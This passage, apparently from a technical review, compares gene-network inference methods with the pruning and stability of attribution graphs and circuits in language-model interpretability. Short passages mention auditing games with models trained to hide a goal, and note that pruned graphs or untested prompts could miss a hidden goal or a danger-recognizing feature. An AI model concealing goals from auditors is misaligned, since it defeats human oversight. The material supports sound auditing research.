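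Researchers can also skip the attention patterns and use the model's predictions of how perturbing a gene would affect the cell. Alwani and Wang, in *Virtual Cell Models Inflate Perturbation Effect Sizes*, fed predictions from Geneformer and three other models into causal algorithms such as GIES. The models exaggerated the effects of perturbations, which made the recovered networks worse. But *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* reports that adding another model's predictions for genes that nobody had perturbed helped methods from the CausalBench competition miss fewer real interactions. Those predictions filled gaps in experimental data, which is easier than replacing the data.

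A bad score in these tests may mean that the model never learned gene regulation, or that it stored what it learned somewhere other than the attention patterns. An attribution graph describes a language model's own computation rather than the outside world, so only the second problem applies to it. The results are a good reason not to infer influence from attention, but they are not direct evidence against attribution graphs, which follow what features write and read.

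### How far the scores reach

No benchmark described here has scored a complete attribution graph of a large model against a known answer, because nobody has such an answer. The known circuits are in small networks with simple tasks, and their nodes are attention heads and MLPs rather than transcoder features. MIB does include larger models, but it scores circuits for a whole task, whereas an attribution graph describes a single prompt. DREAM5 also gives a reason to doubt that rankings of methods will transfer from one network to another. The best methods on the simulated network were not the best on *E. coli* or yeast, even though the simulation copied its wiring from *E. coli*.

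If a method can't recover a circuit that a compiler wrote, there is little reason to trust it on Claude or Llama. Success is weaker evidence, because compiled models lack the main difficulties of a large model, such as unexplained error nodes and features that split as the dictionary grows. Auditing games, which use models that researchers have deliberately trained to hide a goal, come closer to what an auditor faces, but the researchers know only the goal they trained in, not the circuit that carries it out.

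Recall can't be measured for a large model because that requires a complete list of the true edges, but precision can be estimated. Marbach and colleagues did this for *E. coli* by testing 53 predictions that were not in any database. An interpretability researcher could do the same with much less work by drawing edges at random from many attribution graphs, intervening on the source feature in the original model, and reporting how often the target responds as predicted. The contrast between *purR* and *rhaR* suggests reporting the result separately for different types of prompt. From an overall average, readers couldn't tell if a graph-building method was correct for 80 percent of the edges on geography questions but very few on the disguised harmful requests that matter most to an auditor.

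## Removing weak and indirect connections

Gene A correlates with gene C even when A acts on C only through gene B. In a chain of ten genes, a method that draws an edge for every correlation therefore produces nine real edges and 36 false ones.

A cutoff removes some false edges, because correlations weaken along a chain. In a linear chain where neighboring genes correlate at 0.8, genes two steps apart correlate at 0.64 and genes three steps apart at 0.51. But if a real edge elsewhere in the network has a correlation of only 0.5, any cutoff low enough to keep it also keeps some false edges. *Graph reconstruction using covariance-based methods* (Sulaimanov and Koeppl, 2016) shows that a cutoff can recover the right graph in some simple networks but not in others, depending on how strong the indirect correlations are.

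Biologists have several better ways to remove indirect edges, though each also removes some real ones. In attribution graphs, the edges already represent direct effects, but there can be millions of them. Pruning these graphs uses much of the same mathematics as cleaning up a gene network, and it can also delete important parts of the graph.

### Deleting the weakest side of a triangle

ARACNE, one of the methods in the DREAM5 comparison, relies on a theorem called the data processing inequality, which says that passing information through an intermediary can lose some of it but never add any. If A influences C only through B, then

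M(A,C) ≤ min( M(A,B), M(B,C) )

where M is the mutual information between two genes. An indirect edge is therefore the weakest side of its triangle. *minet*, which presents a software package for inferring gene networks, describes how ARACNE uses this. The program drops every pair of genes whose mutual information is below a cutoff. Then it goes through all the triangles and deletes the weakest side of each, provided that side is weaker than the next weakest by more than a chosen tolerance.

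But the weakest side of a triangle can be a real edge. Suppose A acts on C both directly and through B, and the mutual information is 0.9 for A and B, 0.7 for B and C, and 0.4 for A and C. ARACNE deletes the edge from A to C despite the direct effect. Only a tolerance above 0.3 would keep the edge, and a tolerance that large would also keep many false edges.

*Comparison of co-expression measures* suggests setting the tolerance to match the noise in the mutual information estimates, so that it shrinks as the sample grows. This makes sense for chains, but with more data ARACNE becomes more likely to break up real feed-forward loops. With a tolerance of zero, the finished network contains almost no triangles, however many the cell has. ARACNE is certain to recover the true network only if that network is a tree (a graph without loops), all interactions are between pairs of genes, and the mutual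 information is exact.

### Holding the other genes constant

Partial correlation measures how strongly two genes still vary together after accounting for the others. With three genes, the formula is

r(A,C given B) = ( r_AC − r_AB · r_BC ) / √( (1 − r_AB²)(1 − r_BC²) )

If A and B correlate at 0.8 and B and C at 0.7, a pure chain through B would give A and C a correlation of 0.56. Their partial correlation given B would then be zero, and the false edge between them would disappear. If A and C instead correlate at 0.65, the partial correlation is about 0.21, so the edge stays. ARACNE would delete it because it is still the weakest side of the triangle.

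For larger networks, one matrix inversion gives all the partial correlations at once. If Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix (the table of how each pair of genes varies together), the partial correlation of genes i and j is

ρ_ij = −Θ_ij / √( Θ_ii · Θ_jj )

The inversion is impossible when there are more genes than samples, as is usual in biology. Researchers get around this with a penalty that pushes small entries of Θ to zero, but the penalty also deletes real but weak edges.

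A real edge can vanish even with unlimited data. Suppose each unit of A raises C by 0.25, and A and C each raise a third gene, D, by 0.5 per unit, with the same amount of random variation in C and D. The partial correlation of A and C given D is then exactly zero. For a given level of D, a high value of A makes a high value of C less likely, and here this cancels A's real effect on C. Exact cancellation would be rare, but near cancellation is enough to push an edge below the cutoff. Accounting for a shared target can also create a false edge between two genes whose only connection is that both act on it.

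### Network deconvolution

Network deconvolution treats indirect effects as an arithmetic problem. Suppose a one-unit increase in A raises B by 0.5, and a one-unit increase in B raises C by 0.4. A's total effect on C is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, even though its direct effect is zero. If the matrix G holds the direct effects in a linear system, G² holds the effects along all two-step paths, G³ those along three-step paths, and so on. The total effects are

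T = G + G² + G³ + … = G (I − G)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A researcher who knows only the total effects can solve for the direct ones:

G = T (I + T)⁻¹

In the example, the formula subtracts the indirect effect, 0.5 × 0.4, from the total effect of 0.2 and correctly leaves no direct effect of A on C. It can also find edges that no cutoff would. If A also had a direct effect of −0.2 on C, the direct and indirect effects would add up to zero, but the formula would still give −0.2 for the direct effect.

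*Network deconvolution as a general method to distinguish direct dependencies in networks* (Feizi, Marbach and colleagues, 2013, corrected 2015) applied this formula to tables of correlation or mutual information. As *Reverse network diffusion to remove indirect noise for better inference* explains, the calculation replaces each eigenvalue λ of the table with λ/(1 + λ). The eigenvalues measure the strength of patterns that many genes share. An eigenvalue of 4 shrinks to 0.8, while one of 0.5 shrinks only to 0.33, so the strongest shared patterns shrink the most. The series has a finite sum only if every eigenvalue of G lies between −1 and 1, so the user first multiplies the whole table by a scaling factor.

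But correlations differ from total effects. They have no direction, and Sulaimanov and Koeppl point out that a covariance matrix generally contains a separate scaling for each gene, which the deconvolution formula leaves out. For a chain of four genes, they also derived scaling factors at which the method deletes a real edge and keeps the indirect ones. In a simulated chain of six genes, scaling factors between 0.5 and 1.5 made most indirect edges easier to tell from direct ones, but not those spanning three steps. Factors between 1.5 and 2 did not help with any indirect edges. The method also failed when some indirect correlations were stronger than the direct ones, which is when biologists most need an alternative to a simple cutoff.

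### The dispute over deconvolution

The computational biologist Lior Pachter and his student Nicolas Bray attacked the 2013 paper in a series of blog posts. According to Seven Bridges' *Lior Pachter, biological networks, and the future of science*, they alleged that nobody could reproduce its methods, that its mathematics differed from the paper's description and was less widely useful, and that someone had deceptively changed a supplementary figure without notice. Feizi and colleagues responded, and Pachter and Bray replied. The Seven Bridges writer, who works in bioinformatics and has a mathematics degree, admitted to being unqualified to judge the argument fully and thought most colleagues were too. The writer believed this was why so much of the discussion was about Pachter's manners.

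In April 2015, Feizi and colleagues published a correction to six numbers. They had scaled the data by the largest eigenvalue of the observed network, although their supplement specified using the largest eigenvalue of the direct network. The corrected results were mostly better. On the DREAM5 data, the improvement over ARACNE rose from 75 to 87 percent, and the improvement over the consensus of all the competitors rose from 22 to 25 percent. One result, on networks of scientific co-authors, got slightly worse. They also added a figure panel showing the DREAM5 results under different scaling factors.

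The correction supports part of the reproducibility complaint, since anyone who followed the written method would have got different numbers. It does not settle the allegation about the supplementary figure. Sulaimanov and Koeppl's analysis supports the complaint that the mathematics is less general than the paper suggested. Still, deconvolution did improve the DREAM5 rankings, and a method can reorder edges usefully even if its formula poorly describes how correlations arise.

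Silencing, a similar method published the same summer, also drew criticism. Cho, Cosentino and colleagues (2015) argued in *Silence on the relevant literature and errors in implementation* that it was a variant of an older technique, modular response analysis, and that its developers had implemented it incorrectly.

*Combining Mendelian randomization and network deconvolution for inference of causal networks* later applied the deconvolution formula to a more suitable problem. It uses inherited genetic differences as natural experiments to estimate the total causal effect of one trait on another. The formula requires total effects as input, although it still requires the effects to be linear. The 2026 framework in *MR2G* defines total effects by the same series.

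### The same series in the other direction

Ameisen and colleagues prune attribution graphs using the matrix

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

This is the same series that deconvolution inverts. Biologists measure something close to total effects and want the direct ones, whereas interpretability researchers can calculate the direct effects exactly and need the total effects to find out which nodes matter to the output.

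Edges in an attribution graph only run forward through the model, so no path can return to its starting point. The series therefore ends after the longest path, and its sum is finite without a scaling factor.

Running ARACNE's rule or deconvolution on an attribution graph would be a mistake. ARACNE might delete the shortcut from "Dallas" to "Austin" as the weakest side of a triangle, even though the researchers calculated it as a direct effect.

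Whether a connection is direct, however, depends on which nodes are in the graph. In the Copenhagen example, the average path from a token to the output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with a separate transcoder for each layer. The number of steps an auditor counts in a model's reasoning therefore depends partly on the transcoder's design.

### How pruning works

Ameisen and colleagues' algorithm first takes the absolute value of every edge weight, so that −2 counts as much as +2. They mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative. The algorithm then divides the weights of the edges into each node by their sum and stores the resulting shares in a matrix A. If a "Texas" feature receives 60 percent of its input from "Dallas", that entry of A is 0.6, whether its total input is large or small.

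The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and each entry of B is the sum of the strengths of all the paths between two nodes. Suppose "Dallas" supplies 0.6 of the input to "Texas", "Texas" supplies 0.5 of the input to "Austin", and "Dallas" also supplies 0.1 of the input to "Austin" directly. The influence of "Dallas" on "Austin" is then 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.4. A node's influence on the output is the probability that a random walk backwards from the output passes through it, if the walk chooses each step in proportion to the shares. If the graph has several output tokens, the algorithm weights each by the probability that the model gave it.

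The algorithm then ranks the nodes by influence and keeps the top ones that together account for 80 percent of the total. It scores each edge between the remaining nodes by multiplying the edge's share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keeps the highest-scoring edges that make up 98 percent of the total score. This typically leaves about 10 percent of the nodes and 0.2 percent of the edges.

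For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes avoid calculating the full graph. They start from the output, trace back from whichever nodes look most influential so far, and stop after a set number of nodes. They count the nodes they never reach as errors.

Some evidence suggests that influence is a reasonable basis for pruning. On 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues switched off each feature in turn and measured the change in the features after it. The ranking of these changes had a correlation of 0.72 with the ranking the graph predicted. Influence also predicted the effect on the model's output better than direct edges or the feature's activity did. But influence has no sign, so the test between features compared only the sizes of the effects and did not check whether a feature raised or lowered its target.

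### What a smaller graph leaves out

Two scores measure how much of the computation a graph captures. The replacement score is the share of influence that traces back to prompt tokens, or equivalently the probability that the backwards walk ends at a token rather than an error node. The completeness score is less strict. It is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors, with more weight given to influential nodes.

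The replacement score can be much lower than completeness because a single error node ends a walk. If a fifth of the input at every step came from errors, completeness would be 0.8, but only about half of the three-step walks would reach a token. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", Ameisen and colleagues' graphs from cross-layer and per-layer transcoders had almost the same completeness (0.80 and 0.78), but replacement scores of 0.61 and 0.37. The longer paths in per-layer graphs probably explain much of this difference.

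After pruning, the removed nodes count as errors in both scores, which makes it possible to measure what pruning costs. Ameisen and colleagues report the following results for a prompt that asks the model to complete an acronym:

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

The early cuts reduce completeness only slightly. Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.9 removes 99 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.04, while lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 removes only 28 nodes and reduces completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. On this prompt, a threshold of 0.9 looks like a good choice for a computer that can handle 137 nodes, but a person may prefer 55 nodes and accept the lower completeness.

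Ameisen and colleagues call their thresholds "arbitrary" and say they chose them by hand to balance important paths against readability. Biologists have sometimes used a more formal criterion, but it is more likely to mislead people than a cutoff that researchers openly call arbitrary. Sulaimanov and Koeppl describe a popular procedure, used in the WGCNA software package, that sets the cutoff on correlations so that a few genes have many connections and most have few. A network selected for this shape can't be evidence that gene networks have it.

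### Sparsity from training and from pruning

Researchers can get a small attribution graph by training the transcoder with a stronger penalty on active features, so that fewer are active, or by pruning the graph more afterwards. Biologists have the same choice between penalizing edges while they estimate a network and applying a cutoff to the finished estimate.

In their 2025 overview on Neuronpedia, Lindsey and colleagues compared the two approaches on GPT-2 Small, a small, older language model. They trained transcoders with different numbers of active features, pruned the graphs by different amounts and compared the replacement scores of equally sparse graphs. Training alone gave worse results than combining it with pruning, and so did very heavy pruning. They recommend training the transcoder with about five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain. For a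 graph with ten features per token, a researcher would train with 50 to 100 and prune down to ten.

The exact ratio may differ for larger models. The important difference for an auditor is that anyone with the full graph can restore a pruned node and see what it did. If the training penalty stopped the transcoder from learning a feature, the feature's contribution is somewhere in the error nodes, and lowering the pruning threshold won't recover the feature.

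### Losing the nodes that oppose the output

In an invented example, a single token feeds three features, a, b and c, which add +3, −2 and +1 to the output, for a total of 2. When the algorithm discards the signs, it divides each absolute value by their sum, 6, which gives normalized influences of 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17.

With a threshold of 0.8, the algorithm keeps a, which brings the running total to 0.50. Adding b would bring it to 0.83, so the algorithm drops b and c. The result is the same if the token is included in the ranking. The pruned graph shows one feature adding +3 to an output of 2, with no sign that another feature lowered the output.

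Small details of the rule can change this result. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies similar pruning to graphs of an image generator. It also uses thresholds of 80 and 98 percent, but it keeps the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80 percent, including the node that crosses the threshold. This rule would keep b and remove c, so the graph would show +3 and −2 for an output of 2. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, this detail affects only the node at the boundary, whereas the loss of signs affects the whole ranking.

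The problem doesn't show up in the scores either. In the example, pruning lowers the replacement score from 1.0 to 0.5. The drop would be the same if b had added +2 and the output had been 6, because the score measures how much is missing but not whether the missing part supported or opposed the output.

This matters in a safety audit. Suppose the output is the first word of a helpful answer to a dangerous request, and b is a feature that recognizes the danger. The pruned graph would suggest that the model never detected the danger, while the full graph would show that it did and complied anyway, a problem that calls for a different fix. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that attribution generally does not handle inhibition well. A simple safeguard would be to restore the largest negative input to every node that the explanation relies on, whatever the input's rank.

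### Features that were never in the graph

Keeping negative edges does not help reveal a feature that other features have switched off completely. Such a feature's outgoing edges are all zero, so its influence is also zero, and pruning would remove it at any threshold, even if the graph included it.

For example, a famous name suppresses Haiku's "can't answer" features. Suppose one of these features receives +3 by default and −4 from the features for the name. Its total input is −1, so it stays inactive, and the graph omits the −4 that allowed the model to answer.

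Ameisen and colleagues found these features by comparing prompts about a person the model knew, such as Michael Jordan, with prompts about an invented one, "Michael Batkin". They looked for features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan may be one that the famous name suppresses. Researchers can then add it to the Jordan graph by hand and calculate what feeds into it, because the incoming edges still add up to its input even when that input is too low to activate it.

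This works only if the researcher can guess which contrast matters. A feature for a hidden goal may be inactive on every prompt an auditor thinks to try, much as the DREAM5 data contained little information about *rhaR* without an experiment that used rhamnose. As future work, Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time and looking for inactive ones that turn on, which would require less guessing.

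### What to report about a pruned graph

Since pruning can change what a graph appears to show, a reader needs enough detail to judge what it removed. A useful report on any pruned attribution graph would include the following:

- **Size and rules.** The report should give the number of nodes and edges before and after pruning, both thresholds, and what happens to the node that crosses the line. It should also state any limit on how many nodes the software explored, since such a limit removes nodes before pruning starts.
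- **Both scores, before and after.** The scores of the full graph show what the transcoder missed, and the drop shows what pruning added to that. The number of features active per token belongs here too.
- **Error nodes.** Mazur and colleagues exempt error nodes from pruning, so a reader can see where the explanation runs out. Their pruning leaves them with about 2.4 times fewer nodes and ten times fewer edges, and raises the average error in the sums by about four percentage points.
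- **Signed sums.** For the output and each feature named in the explanation, the report should compare the sum of the remaining edges with the true value and list the largest negative input that pruning removed.
- **Merged positions.** Mazur and colleagues combine copies of a feature at different positions into one node, which makes their graphs about ten times smaller. They warn that this can hide cancellations. A feature that adds +2 at one position and −2 at another would appear to do nothing.
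- **Contrasting prompts.** The report should say which prompts the researchers compared to look for suppressed features, and which inactive features they added.

These scores apply to the pruned graph, but most readers see a diagram that is usually much smaller. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score their final diagrams because they often leave out features that are necessary but uninteresting, such as one that detects a math problem. A diagram with six boxes may therefore explain much less of the output than the 0.70 reported for the graph behind it. The caption should include this caveat.

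An honest caption for the invented three-feature graph would include the fact that pruning kept only one feature, which contributes +3 to an output of 2. It would also include the drop in replacement score from 1.0 to 0.5 and the largest missing negative input, which is −2 from b.

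## Checking whether the graph survives a repeat

A careful report on a pruned graph describes what the pruning removed, but it doesn't show whether another researcher would get the same graph. Biologists check this by inferring a gene network again with some of the data left out, or with new data from the same kind of cell. Large parts of the network often change.

Recalculating an attribution graph from the same transcoder and prompt tests only the software. A more informative repeat changes something that shouldn't affect the explanation, such as the wording of the prompt or the random seed used to train the transcoder. In studies from 2025 and 2026, changes like these replaced many of the features or edges that researchers would have reported. Some of this instability comes from flaws in the methods, but some reflects real differences in how a model handles different prompts.

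### Too few experiments to settle the edges

The 4,377 genes of *E. coli* form almost 10 million possible pairs (Colby, McClure and colleagues, 2018, *Improving network inference algorithms using resampling methods*). The DREAM5 dataset for this bacterium is unusually large, with 805 experimental conditions.

An invented example shows why that isn't enough. Suppose gene T has three possible regulators, A, B and C, whose effects add together. In one experiment, A and B each rise by one unit and T rises by one. In another, B and C each rise by one unit and T again rises by one. B alone could explain both results, with an effect of 1, but so could A and C, with an effect of 1 each and none from B. Both explanations fit perfectly and share no edges. An experiment that raised only B would distinguish them, but a network with millions of possible edges needs far more such experiments than anyone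 has run.

Inference methods usually break the tie with a built-in preference, such as one for fewer edges. When the data is noisy and two explanations fit almost equally well, leaving out a few experiments can change which one the method picks. Colby and colleagues removed growing numbers of conditions at random and ran CLR, a mutual information method, on what remained. The more conditions they removed, the more the inferred network differed from the one based on all the data.

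### Leaving out part of the data

The standard check is the bootstrap. A researcher with 100 experiments draws 100 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear several times and about 37 don't appear at all. The researcher infers a network from this sample, repeats the process perhaps a hundred times, and records how often each edge appears.

Stability selection, which the statisticians Meinshausen and Bühlmann introduced in 2010, turns these counts into a rule. It runs the inference on many random halves of the data and keeps an edge only if at least a share π of the runs select it. If each run selects q edges on average from p candidates, the expected number of false edges is at most

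q² / ( (2π − 1) · p )

With 10,000 candidates, 100 selections per run and a cutoff of 0.9, the limit is 1.25 false edges. The proof assumes that the method does no worse than guessing and that every false edge is equally likely to be selected. Gene data often breaks the second assumption, because a gene that rises and falls with the true regulator is much easier to mistake for it than an unrelated gene is.

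Averaging the resampled networks can also make the result more accurate, but only with enough data. When Colby and colleagues averaged 200 CLR networks, each from a random 5 percent of the 805 conditions, accuracy rose by about 6 percent. When they started with only 40 conditions, closer to what a single laboratory might collect, plain CLR was more accurate than the averaged version.

Filosi, Visintainer and colleagues (2014), in *Stability Indicators in Network Reconstruction*, proposed four measures of how much a network changes when data is missing. One is the average distance between the full-data network and the networks from partial data, and another is the average distance among the partial-data networks themselves. The other two measure how much the weight of each edge and the number of connections of each node vary. Lower values mean more stability in all four. For the distance between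 two networks, they use

HIM = √( (H² + IM²) / 2 )

where H is the average difference in the weights of matching edges. IM compares the overall shapes of the networks, using the frequencies at which each would vibrate if its edges were springs.

They tested the measures on tissue from 240 liver cancer patients. The nodes were 210 human microRNAs, short RNA molecules that regulate genes. With CLR, the average distances from the full-data networks were:

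| Tissue | Patients | A tenth left out | Half left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, tumor | 210 | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Men, non-tumor | 210 | 0.009 | 0.033 |
| Women, tumor | 30 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Women, non-tumor | 30 | 0.032 | 0.094 |

Leaving out a tenth of the patients changed the women's networks about 3.6 times as much as the men's, most likely because there were only 30 women. The distances look small partly because H counts edges missing from both networks as agreement. Two networks that each contain 2 percent of the possible edges, with none in common, still agree on 96 percent of the possible edges.

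The ranking of individual edges was less encouraging. Filosi and colleagues collected the most stable edges from the four networks, seven in all. The top edge in both of the men's networks joined two probes for the same molecule, which was later removed from the microRNA database as a misclassified piece of another kind of RNA. In two more of the seven, both probes matched the same sequence. But when they compared these patients with a second group of 166, the second most stable edge was the same in both groups, and it joined two microRNAs strongly linked to cancer.

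### Comparing two datasets from the same tissue

Biologists need a second dataset to detect a bias that affects the whole of the first, such as a quirk of one laboratory's equipment, because resampling can't reveal it. Kang, Thieffry and Cantini (2021), in *Evaluating the Reproducibility of Single-Cell Gene Regulatory Network Inference Algorithms*, tried six methods on seven matching pairs of datasets. One pair came from human retina, one from immune cells (T cells) in colorectal tumors, and five from different types of cell involved in forming blood. They kept the 100,000 strongest edges of each network and calculated the share that the two networks in a pair had in common.

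GENIE3 was the most reproducible method overall. Its two retina networks, each from about 20,000 cells, shared 45.9 percent of their edges. For blood cells, the overlap ranged from 26 to 56 percent depending on the cell type, except for T cells, where it was only 3 percent, probably because one of the two datasets contained just 35 cells. Another method, which uses partial correlations, gave mathematically impossible values (above 1 or below −1) for some datasets, probably because there were many more genes than cells.

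Kang and colleagues also split a single retina dataset in two and compared the halves, to rule out differences between laboratories. The overlap fell for every method as they reduced the number of cells, so a shortage of data causes instability even when one laboratory made all the measurements.

Most interpretability studies measure overlap with the Jaccard index, which gives lower values than these percentages. It is the number of edges the two networks share divided by the number of distinct edges across both. If the networks have the same number of edges and share a fraction s of them, the index is s / (2 − s), so the retina result of 45.9 percent becomes 0.30.

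### Features that depend on the random seed

A gene is the same in both datasets, but two transcoders trained on the same model have different nodes. Many different dictionaries reconstruct the model's activity about equally well, and the seed, a number that fixes the random starting values, helps determine which one training reaches.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, measured how much the features depend on the random seed. They trained pairs of sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They then matched the features of one dictionary to those of the other with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. A feature counted as shared if matching by the pattern that activates it and matching by the direction it writes both gave the same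 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 on each.

Only 30 percent of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across random seeds. The figure was 42 percent for a 32,000-feature dictionary for the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries trained with different seeds, about 35 percent of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. Overlap was lower for larger dictionaries and increased with longer training. Many of the unmatched features had clear meanings, so an auditor can't assume that an easily interpreted feature will reappear.

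An unmatched feature may still describe something real. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on one layer of GPT-2 and counted how many of the other 95 contained a match for each feature. About 52 percent of features reappeared in at least 95 percent of the dictionaries, while about 10 percent reappeared in at most 5 percent. This test is easier to pass than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only the directions that features write and allows several features to match the same one.

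The unstable features mostly responded to superficial patterns such as punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them barely affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones to make up for how rarely the unstable ones fire.

The individual unstable features rarely came back, but the region of the model's activity that they covered did. An invented example in three dimensions shows how this can happen. One dictionary learns the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another learns (2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3, which are also at right angles to one another. No direction in one dictionary has a cosine above 0.67 with any in the other, so the 0.7 rule finds no matches. Yet both sets span the whole space, which an auditor would see by comparing them as groups.

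Gerasimov and colleagues produced the same effect in simulated data, where they knew the true features. Features that were crowded into a two-dimensional region had about a 25 percent chance of reappearing with a new seed, and the others almost always reappeared. The researchers note that this doesn't prove every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

More training doesn't solve the problem. In the GPT-2 dictionaries, the unstable share levelled off at about 8 percent after 10 billion tokens. An older type of sparse autoencoder had almost no unstable features, but it explained 83 percent of the variance instead of 89 percent with about the same number of features active.

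Transcoders look worse in the one direct test. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders of several sizes on one layer of Gemma 3 4B and looked for features with a close match (a cosine above 0.7 for both what they read and what they write) in the other transcoder of the pair:

| Features in dictionary | Features shared between seeds | Share of dictionary | Share of feature activations |
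|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 30% | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 20% | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 13% | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 8% | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 2% | 13.7% |

A dictionary about thirty times larger had only slightly more than twice as many reproducible features. At every size except the largest, most of the reproducible features were near copies of single neurons. At the largest size, about one in seven feature activations came from a feature that also appeared in the dictionary trained with the other seed, so most of the candidate nodes in an attribution graph would have no close match in a repeat.

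This seems to conflict with the finding that stable features account for most of the effect in GPT-2. The matching rule here was stricter, most of the dictionaries were larger, and a transcoder has a different task from a sparse autoencoder, so it is unclear which difference matters most. The test also covered only one layer and one training method. With another method, Shabalin and Piotrowski found many shared features that were not copies of neurons.

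Researchers can also train for stability. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training on a small Pythia model. The share of working features that met Paulo and Belrose's strict criterion rose from under 2 percent to about 35 percent across three seeds. But in the setting they examined most closely, the penalty also cut the number of working features from 16,384 to 1,699. On those figures, the number of shared features grew from at most about 330 to about 600, a much smaller gain than the rise in their share. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that simply training a smaller dictionary would give much of the benefit.

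### Circuits that change with the prompts

Circuits made of attention heads and MLPs don't depend on a seed in this way, because their nodes are parts of the model. But researchers usually find these circuits by averaging each edge's importance over many prompts, so the result can depend on which prompts they use.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard applied the biologists' bootstrap to this problem in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2026). They studied GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on three simple tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject. The main method they tested, EAP-IG, uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if an edge carried its value from a contrasting prompt (such as "The books" instead of "The book"). They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and found a circuit for each.

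Pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.561. The average was 0.790 when the researchers generated new prompts of the same kind and 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Paraphrasing seems to change the circuits less than resampling does, but the averages aren't quite comparable because the paraphrasing test left out the verb task.

Some of the variation comes from differences between prompts, which better estimates could not remove. When Méloux and colleagues measured the effects of edges in GPT-2 Small exactly, a typical edge's effect varied from prompt to prompt by about half its average size. With a fast gradient estimate, the variation was often larger than the average itself. Better estimates could remove this additional noise.

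The researcher's choice of settings mattered even more. On one Llama task, a nine-edge circuit shared only one edge with the six-edge reference circuit, for a Jaccard index of 0.071. Both circuits matched the full model poorly, giving a different top answer on 69 percent of prompts. On another task, two circuits with an index of 0.086 gave a different top answer only about a fifth of the time, so very different circuits can perform about equally well.

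In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) distinguish three types of variation and draw a different conclusion about each.

*Resampling variance* is the change in a circuit when researchers draw new prompts from the same source. Wu and colleagues trace part of it to how EAP-IG scores edges. EAP-IG shifts the input gradually from the contrasting prompt to the real one, then multiplies the total change in an edge's activity by the average effect of one unit of activity on the output. Suppose the activity rises by 9 during the first half of the shift, when each unit adds 1 to the output, and by 1 during the second half, when each unit adds nothing. The edge has added 9 to the output, but EAP-IG scores it 10 × 0.5 = 5. Their method, CEAP, multiplies within each step before adding up the steps, and gets 9. Across repeated samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's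 circuits overlapped with one another at least about as much as EAP-IG's did, and often more.

*Rephrasing variance* is harder to remove, because the model itself seems to cause it. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on the verb task in GPT-2 Small. The prompts fell into two groups by sentence template, and circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost nothing in common across groups. In one case, a circuit that favored plural verbs on one prompt made the model favor singular verbs when the researchers used it to intervene on another. They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

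That conclusion goes further than the evidence, which comes mostly from small, old models and a few narrow tasks. But it suggests a reason to be wary of the high overlap that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases. An average over many prompts can blend several circuits, and two such blends may look alike even if the model uses neither on any single prompt.

*Sample-wise variance* means that a circuit scores well on average but terribly on some individual prompts. Wu and colleagues argue that most of this variance is harmless. Their error measure, unfaithfulness, is the distance between 1 and a ratio like MIB's faithfulness score. The ratio is the change in the circuit's output between the contrasting prompt and the real one, divided by the same change in the full model's output. If the full model's output changes by 0.80 and the circuit's by 0.60, the unfaithfulness is 0.25. If the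 model's output changes by only 0.01 and the circuit's by 0.05, the unfaithfulness is 4, even though the gap between them has shrunk from 0.20 to 0.04. In their experiments, the worst scores usually came from prompts where the full model's output barely changed.

A ratio with a tiny denominator makes a poor alarm, but an auditor shouldn't ignore it. If the output is a rare harmful answer, a circuit that overstates its probability fivefold describes the behavior badly, however small the absolute gap. Reporting both the gap and the ratio helps avoid false alarms and missed errors.

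Rephrasing matters most for attribution graphs, because each graph describes a single prompt. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) describes a test with five wordings of the same question. For questions about the United States, the sets of features had an average Jaccard index of 0.465. The features that reappeared behaved consistently, usually peaking on the same token, so rewording mostly changed which features took part.

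### Counting the overlap

Suppose two runs each keep 55 nodes and share 30 of them. Together they contain 55 + 55 − 30 = 80 distinct nodes, so the Jaccard index is 30/80 = 0.375. The overlap is 30/55, or about 55 percent, by the measure Kang and colleagues use.

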